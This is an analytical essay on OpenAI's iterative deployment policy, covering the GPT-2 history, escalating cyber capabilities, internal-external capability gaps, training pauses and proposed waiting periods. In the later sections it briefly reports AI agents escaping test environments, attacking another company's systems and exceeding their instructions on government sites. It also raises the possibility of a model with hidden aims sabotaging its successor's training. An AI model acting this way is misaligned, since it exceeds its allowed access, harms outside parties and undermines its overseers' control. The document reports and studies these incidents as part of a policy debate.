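OpenAI's example of misplaced caution was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It withheld the full model because it feared malicious uses, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months afterwards, the full model. In 2025, OpenAI described its initial caution as how a company behaves when it believes in a discontinuous world, where AI advances in sudden jumps.

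Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also said that none of the caution had rested on a discontinuous view of AGI.

Brundage seems to be right about the history. Releasing a model in stages and watching for harm at each one is about as clear an example of iterative deployment as there could be. The downside was also small, since researchers had to wait only months for the full model. Mowshowitz adds that critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, a step it could not have undone if the fears had proved correct. Nobody knew beforehand that little harm would follow, so the outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake.

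OpenAI may have accepted a small part of this. The passage Mowshowitz quoted has "when we didn't release the model", while OpenAI's current page has "when we initially didn't release the model". OpenAI still attributes the decision to the discontinuous view.

Brundage was more worried about what the new account implied for later decisions. He thought it put the burden of proof on people who want to delay a release. Unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, the company should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. The 2025 document doesn't state such a rule, and it says OpenAI should act before risks fully materialise. But it presents its only example of a cautious release as excessive, so his reading is understandable.

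### Whether the stakes are still low

Learning from mistakes is a good policy only if the mistakes are tolerable. Altman wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". This was a reasonable description of the stakes with GPT-4, but it was bound to stop being true because the purpose of the policy was to keep releasing stronger models.

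Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, attacked this part of the argument. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them, and accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public". Altman acknowledges part of the danger in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that a small misalignment can do a lot of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system.

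OpenAI's 2025 document contains an answer to the general objection, though it does not name Chaudhry. The company says it tests models before and after release and uses several layers of protection so that a single failure does not cause harm. If the risks became unacceptable, it might restrict a model to trusted users or constrained environments, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. These restrictions would reduce the risk, but they would also keep most of the public from experiencing each new model, and that experience was one of the original reasons for release.

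The stakes are no longer low. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the model's phased release had begun. A mistake with such a model could do great harm even if the model were only slightly stronger than the one before.

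When OpenAI restated the policy in April 2026, it no longer based its argument on low stakes. "Our principles" says that society needs time to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it. It also says that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and calls for a society-wide defence that would work against any pathogen. It describes iterative deployment as only one of OpenAI's safety strategies, alongside making the systems themselves safe. This position is more defensible than the 2023 one, but it depends on other people building those defences in time.

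### The promise to change course

Altman's essay says that if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". He gives empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race as examples of harms, but doesn't say how large they would have to be. Mowshowitz considers the decision to stop crucial to the policy, writing that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if you use it in part to ...".

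The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* turns the promise into rules. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject.

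The same update weakened the promise in another way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but might now release even one that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. Holding back may prevent little harm once a comparable model is available, but if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them. This is close to the unsafe race Altman had given as a reason to change course.

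OpenAI did slow down in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, tied the pace of development to its safeguards, and the company paused some of its training that summer and autumn. In late September it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). These decisions are evidence that the promise was not empty, but they don't show that OpenAI would have acted without outside pressure. In June, for instance, the US government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

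OpenAI's precautions now also begin well before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The 2023 essay mentioned possible reviews before training, but OpenAI planned then to learn mainly from models in public use.

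A company that changes course alone still risks losing ground to its rivals. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki was calling for voluntary slowdowns across the industry and mandatory safety rules. A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed "pacing the frontier" through collective action by the leading laboratories, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor compliance. Altman had written in 2023 that such coordination would probably be important at critical junctures. OpenAI said in its October 2026 paper that concrete proposals for it would follow "soon".

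## Whether releasing in steps keeps the impact gradual

Before publishing "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman shared a draft with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The draft said that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. Soares commented that he expected sharp changes and didn't think continuous deployment would smooth them out. Altman left that sentence unchanged but softened another that Soares had criticised. The draft said that deploying weaker versions of the technology would "avoid" a situation where people have only one chance to get it right, and Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the published essay.

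Soares said he wasn't trying to argue the point there, but elsewhere in his comments he guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. That would be a sudden change even if people had already used many weaker models. Impact could also jump for more ordinary reasons, some of which have already appeared.

### Small improvements with large effects

Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent of each other. Its chance of finishing the task is its reliability on one step raised to the 50th power.

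| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A modest improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a system completes a long task. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step raises the success rate from about 8% to about 61%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

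More frequent releases would help somewhat. If the developer also released versions with reliabilities of 96%, 97% and 98%, users would see success rates of 13%, 22% and 36% along the way. However, an employer may still wait until the system is good enough and then hand over the task all at once.

These switches would happen at different times across an economy, because tasks differ in length and in how much failure people will accept. So I wouldn't expect thresholds alone to make AI's total economic impact jump.

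Jumps in ability between releases matter more when a single ability is dangerous by itself. One attacker could do great harm with a model that can break into well-protected computer systems, even if most businesses have barely changed how they work.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Impact can also jump when an existing technology reaches many more people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a version of GPT-3.5, which had finished training early that year. Developers had been able to pay for access to similar models for some time. The main changes were extra training for conversation, a simple chat page and free access.

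Altman announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days of its release. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and Altman said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users. Institutions had little time to prepare. New York City's public schools, for example, blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the ban in May.

OpenAI had been releasing stronger and stronger models to developers since 2020, so this jump happened under something close to iterative deployment. Most of the public had not used the earlier models, so those releases did little to prepare them. Still, the jump would probably have been larger if OpenAI had waited and made GPT-4 its first public chatbot. Releasing in steps can make a jump smaller without preventing it, and it prepares only the people who use each release.

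### The internal-external gap

The public can only adapt to models it knows about. The internal-external gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best unreleased model and its best public one. Some gap is unavoidable because testing takes time. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later.

The gap now appears to be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer think these can be released safely. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think they should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that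 its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Faster progress widens the gap even if the delay before release stays the same. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how many times longer the internal model's time horizon would be than the released model's, both at that rate and at one doubling a year.

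| Delay before release | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 10 times |

With a six-month delay before public release, a developer whose best public model handles one-day tasks would have an internal model that handles three-day tasks. Progress could look smooth to the developer's employees while the public saw large jumps.

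The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in either direction would change the six-month factor from 3.2 to 2.9 or 3.6.

It is much less clear that the trend describes ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's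 figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the gap in practical usefulness is probably growing more slowly than the table suggests.

The delay may also grow. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that companies will have less and less reason to release their best models. A public release requires safeguards against misuse, arrangements with cloud providers, legal work and training for everyday uses such as designing slides, none of which is necessary for a model that only does AI research inside the company. Patel also expects new releases to become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, and thinks companies will care more about reaching superintelligence first than about selling current models. This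 is plausible, but companies also need revenue to pay for their computing, which gives them a strong reason to keep releasing some models.

According to Scientific American, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

### Effects without a release

Releasing a model in steps does not protect people from harm it causes before its release. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking security incidents. In one of them, Kahn reports, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

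Good effects can also arrive before a model is released. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians had to absorb these results without having been able to use the models that produced them.

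The most important effect may be on AI research. Kahn reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. This doesn't mean research was going four times as fast, because people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

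*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, a six-month delay before release now covers about as much progress as a year did in that earlier period.

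Altman concedes that AI could accelerate its own development. A public release schedule does not slow that process if the models doing the research never leave the company, and this is the biggest problem for the premise that releasing in steps keeps the impact gradual.

### The case that adoption will stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reason to expect gradual impact anyway. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. AI has most of its economic effect in the last stage, whose speed depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Electric motors, for instance, took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working before they got most of the benefit. Adoption is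 even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, a sudden advance in a laboratory would still affect the economy gradually.

The evidence so far mostly fits the claim that AI's impact is gradual. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement of workers. They also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, so the effects may be concentrated among people starting their careers. According to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), only a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Trying a free website is much easier than reorganising a company, which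 helps explain why millions of individuals took up ChatGPT within weeks of its launch while most businesses still don't use AI four years later.

These figures describe systems that mostly need a person to supervise them. They can't show how quickly employers would adopt a system that does an entire job. Such a system might require much less reorganisation, because a company could assign it work as it would a contractor. Patel agrees that AI has not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, but thinks it could start to do so in a year or two. Law, liability and customers' distrust would still slow adoption, but nobody knows by how much.

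Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker outside the ordinary economy. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt it. AI companies can adopt their own models for research almost immediately, since they control the work and already have the computing power. So ordinary jobs may well change gradually while cybersecurity and AI research change fast.

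### Staggered releases and pauses

In 2026, OpenAI and the US government both departed from simple iterative deployment. The government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which meant a short list of trusted partners would get the model first. According to Stan, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. The request came out of talks with the government's cybersecurity and science policy offices.

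A staggered release can prevent a jump in adoption like ChatGPT's, and it gives defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers have the same tools. But everyone without early access gets less experience with the newest model.

Releasing in steps also does nothing about dangers inside the company, which OpenAI addressed by pausing training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. It paused again in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had just disclosed several incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said the pause came after a research model gained limited internet access, that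 it ended on 1 October, and that the company expected to have to pause again. Pauses like these slow the development of models as well as their release, so they can provide time that a release schedule can't.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow down the use of AI to build stronger AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would include a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer.

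Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

The modelled effects are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

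Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting achieves so little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both analyses use a model from the AI Futures Project, and such forecasts are very uncertain. But simple arithmetic also suggests that 14 days is too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

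### Patel's amendment

Amodei's rule would slow the research loop without requiring companies to show the public any of the models in it. Patel proposes that a company not be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and make it harder for the leading company to gain too much power. Companies could still take as long as they needed to build safeguards before a release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

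The obvious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon, and monitoring might not catch it. Patel replies that a company with such unreliable safeguards shouldn't trust the model to build its successor either. He compares keeping the model for internal use to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He thinks the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build the next one.

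This is convincing when the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, since a model with hidden aims could sabotage its successor's training, but it is less convincing when the danger is misuse. An obedient model might be fairly safe when used by a few hundred vetted researchers but dangerous when available to hundreds of millions of strangers, some of whom want to build weapons. Patel's rule would stop a company from using such a model for AI research until it had solved the misuse problem, which might take years. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome that, but it is a much bigger restriction than a 90-day wait.

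The rule would do more than OpenAI's original policy to keep the public's experience close to the frontier, because a company could no longer use a series of unreleased models to build each new one. Some gap could remain, since a company could still use its released models to develop stronger ones and keep those private. Regulators would also have to define "public release", or a company might satisfy the rule with a model so expensive or restricted that hardly anyone could use it.
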